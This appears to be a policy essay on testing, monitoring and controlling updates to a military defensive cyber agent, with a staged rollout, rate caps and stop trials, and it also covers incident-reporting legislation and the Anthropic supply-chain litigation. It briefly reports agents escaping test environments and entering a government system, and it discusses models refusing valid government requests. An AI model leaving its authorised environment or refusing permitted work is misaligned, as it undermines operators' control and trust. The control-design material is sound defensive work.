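The supplier offers a new model for the defensive agent. It detects intrusions sooner and isolates up to 8 machines a second instead of up to 5.

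1. **Delivery (day 1).** The supplier hands over signed files and a list of changes. The old version stays in charge of the live network. Testers compare hashes and confirm that only the model has changed.
2. **Replay (days 2–3).** The new model works through 30 days of recorded alerts, on which the old one made 86,400 proposals. The two disagree on 2 per cent, or 1,728 cases. Specialists check all those that involve servers, about 173 if servers make up their usual tenth, and a random 300 of the rest.
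3. **Control trials (days 4–6).** The monitor acts at 90 isolated machines and takes two seconds. At the new speed the total would reach 90 + (8 × 2) = 106, which is over the commander's limit of 100. A ten-second stop would also allow 80 more isolations instead of 50. The engineers therefore cap the rate at 5 a second in the switch. Because they have changed the switch, the testers repeat every control trial. At 20 minutes each, the 300 stop trials alone take 25 hours on four replica networks.
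4. **Reviewer trials (days 7–8).** Controllers review a queue that contains 100 planted errors. They must catch at least 87 to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their true catch rate is above 80 per cent.
5. **Silent running (days 9–22).** The new model watches the live network and records what it would have done, but has no permission to act.
6. **Approval (day 23).** The official responsible for the network approves the version. The commander signs limits that contain the new hashes, and renews the class approvals.
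7. **Small start (days 23–29).** The new version takes over 500 machines and the old one keeps the other 9,500. At 6 proposals an hour, it makes about 1,000 in the week. If independent checks find them all correct, the error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.
8. **Full use (day 30).** The new version takes over the whole network. The old one stays ready, and a breach of the limits or a missed stop deadline brings it back.

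Staff should rehearse the return to the old version while 50 or so machines are isolated, because the old version may be unable to read the new version's notes about those machines. Step 3 would have been much shorter if the designers had put the rate cap in the switch from the start. A limit that doesn't depend on the model makes every later update easier to test.

If the network suffers five serious intrusions a month and the new model would catch 4 per cent more of them, delaying the update by a month means 0.2 more missed intrusions on average. The commander can compare that with the harm from a faulty update, which could cut off 500 machines in under two minutes.

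For an urgent fix, such as one for a flaw an intruder is already exploiting, the unit could skip the silent running and limit the new version to proposing actions for a person to approve. The unit would then have to finish the missing steps within a fixed time or go back to the old version.

### Reporting incidents

Some faults will get through these tests, and a unit that finds one should warn everyone else who uses the same version. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 proposed actions, a unit whose system proposes 120 actions an hour would meet it about every 83 hours. Twelve such units together would meet it about every 7 hours, and a report from the first to find it could warn the other eleven.

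The House of Representatives wants to write such reporting into law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill the House passed on 22 July would set up a programme to identify, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through operation. The House Armed Services Committee placed the programme in section 1501, which would amend title 10, the permanent law on the armed forces. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls the programme the first of its kind and notes that it provides for protected disclosures, but finds the other details vague. The committee's bill also included a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk, so its members evidently thought speed and reporting were compatible.

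The programme does not appear to have become law by early December. In July a vote to open debate on the Senate's own version failed, 50 to 46. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a compromise bill.

Until then, the duty to report has to come from contracts and orders. The September instruction requires suppliers to report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities, but an agent can isolate the wrong server without any vulnerability in its code. A contract could require suppliers to report any action outside the authorised limits, or any stop that misses its deadline, within 24 hours and to include the hashes of the version involved. The requirement should also cover attempts the monitor blocked, since these can reveal a fault before it does harm. The time limit matters because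 notice can otherwise be slow, as it was after OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government system.

### What suppliers can enforce

Companies that supply AI models often restrict how customers may use them. They can enforce a restriction by contract only if the government agrees to it. Even then, they can usually only sue or refuse further work, and neither stops an operation already under way. If the model runs on a classified network, the supplier may never learn of a breach. The June presidential memorandum also rules out giving the supplier a remote off switch.

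In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over such restrictions. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the Pentagon would accept none, citing national security. The government then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and two courts reached different results.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found one of the government's two supply-chain risk designations of Anthropic invalid and an unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It concluded that a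 supplier's limits on use can count as a supply-chain risk even without hostile intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The rulings differ partly because the statutes do. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the first case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the statute in the second concerns sabotage by "any person". Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

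While that ruling stands, a supplier who insists on limits to military use risks losing government business. Suppliers can more safely negotiate terms about their own responsibilities, such as which configurations they support, who pays for retests, and whether a warranty still applies after the government changes the model.

The ruling also affects how suppliers should deliver updates. The court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. A supplier can reduce that concern by delivering each update as files for the government to test and install, as in the example above.

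The court also cited cases in which the model had reportedly refused the government's requests. Testers should measure refusals like any other behaviour. If the defensive agent's model refused 1 in 500 valid isolations, then at 120 proposals an hour it would refuse one about every four hours. The commander needs to know the refusal rate before relying on the agent.

The buyer needs rights to inspect and keep what it has bought. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both chambers' bills would make "government purpose rights" the default. These rights broadly let the government use and modify software for its own purposes. The Senate's version covers only noncommercial products, so it would probably exclude a commercial AI model. The contract should therefore secure the right to test the model independently, archive it for investigators, and keep running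 the old version after the supplier withdraws it. Without that last right, the unit may have no working version to go back to when an update fails.

### If rivals ignore the standard

Most of the standard's controls work even if rivals ignore it, as they may well do. The usual objection is that a force that complies when its rivals don't will field its systems later and fight at a disadvantage. But if the defensive agent malfunctions and isolates 500 machines, those machines belong to the force that deployed it, and a stop and a rate cap limit the damage whatever an adversary does.

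The objection about delay is stronger. The model update above takes a month, and an adversary who skips the tests could field a comparable update the next day. Nobody seems to have measured how much such controls slow real cyber programmes; Lugo and Davis studied the guidance but not how long it takes to follow. A standard can't remove the delay, but it can reduce it by automating trials, keeping the monitor separate from the model and providing a faster route for urgent updates.

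Supporters of a standard can answer the objection about delay by arguing that commanders need predictable systems. This reply has the most evidence, though it is indirect. Researchers at the Army Cyber Institute describe commanders holding back systems they don't trust, and the agents that left their test environments in 2026 gave commanders good reason to be wary. But no published study compares units that have such a standard with units that don't, so it's uncertain whether clear pass marks would lead to earlier use.

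Allies also need compatible controls for one country to take over or stop another's agent. The evidence for this comes from drones, for which NATO members wrote a common interface, though it doesn't guarantee full interoperability. There seems to be no public record of one country stopping another's cyber agent, so an alliance should test this on a cyber range before relying on it.

The idea that shared rules could prevent misreading has the least support. A government that found a foreign agent in its network might react more calmly if it believed that the agent could not spread or keep running after its authorization expired. But the government would have to take the other side's word for this, or study captured code that might not represent the other copies. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is an encouraging precedent, but it covered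 conduct that captains could see, such as whether the other ship kept its distance. Researchers could run two opposing agents on the same cyber range, with and without common limits, to learn whether the limits slow an escalation between machines. It is harder to test how a government would interpret the same events, and exercises with real officials would be a better guide to that.
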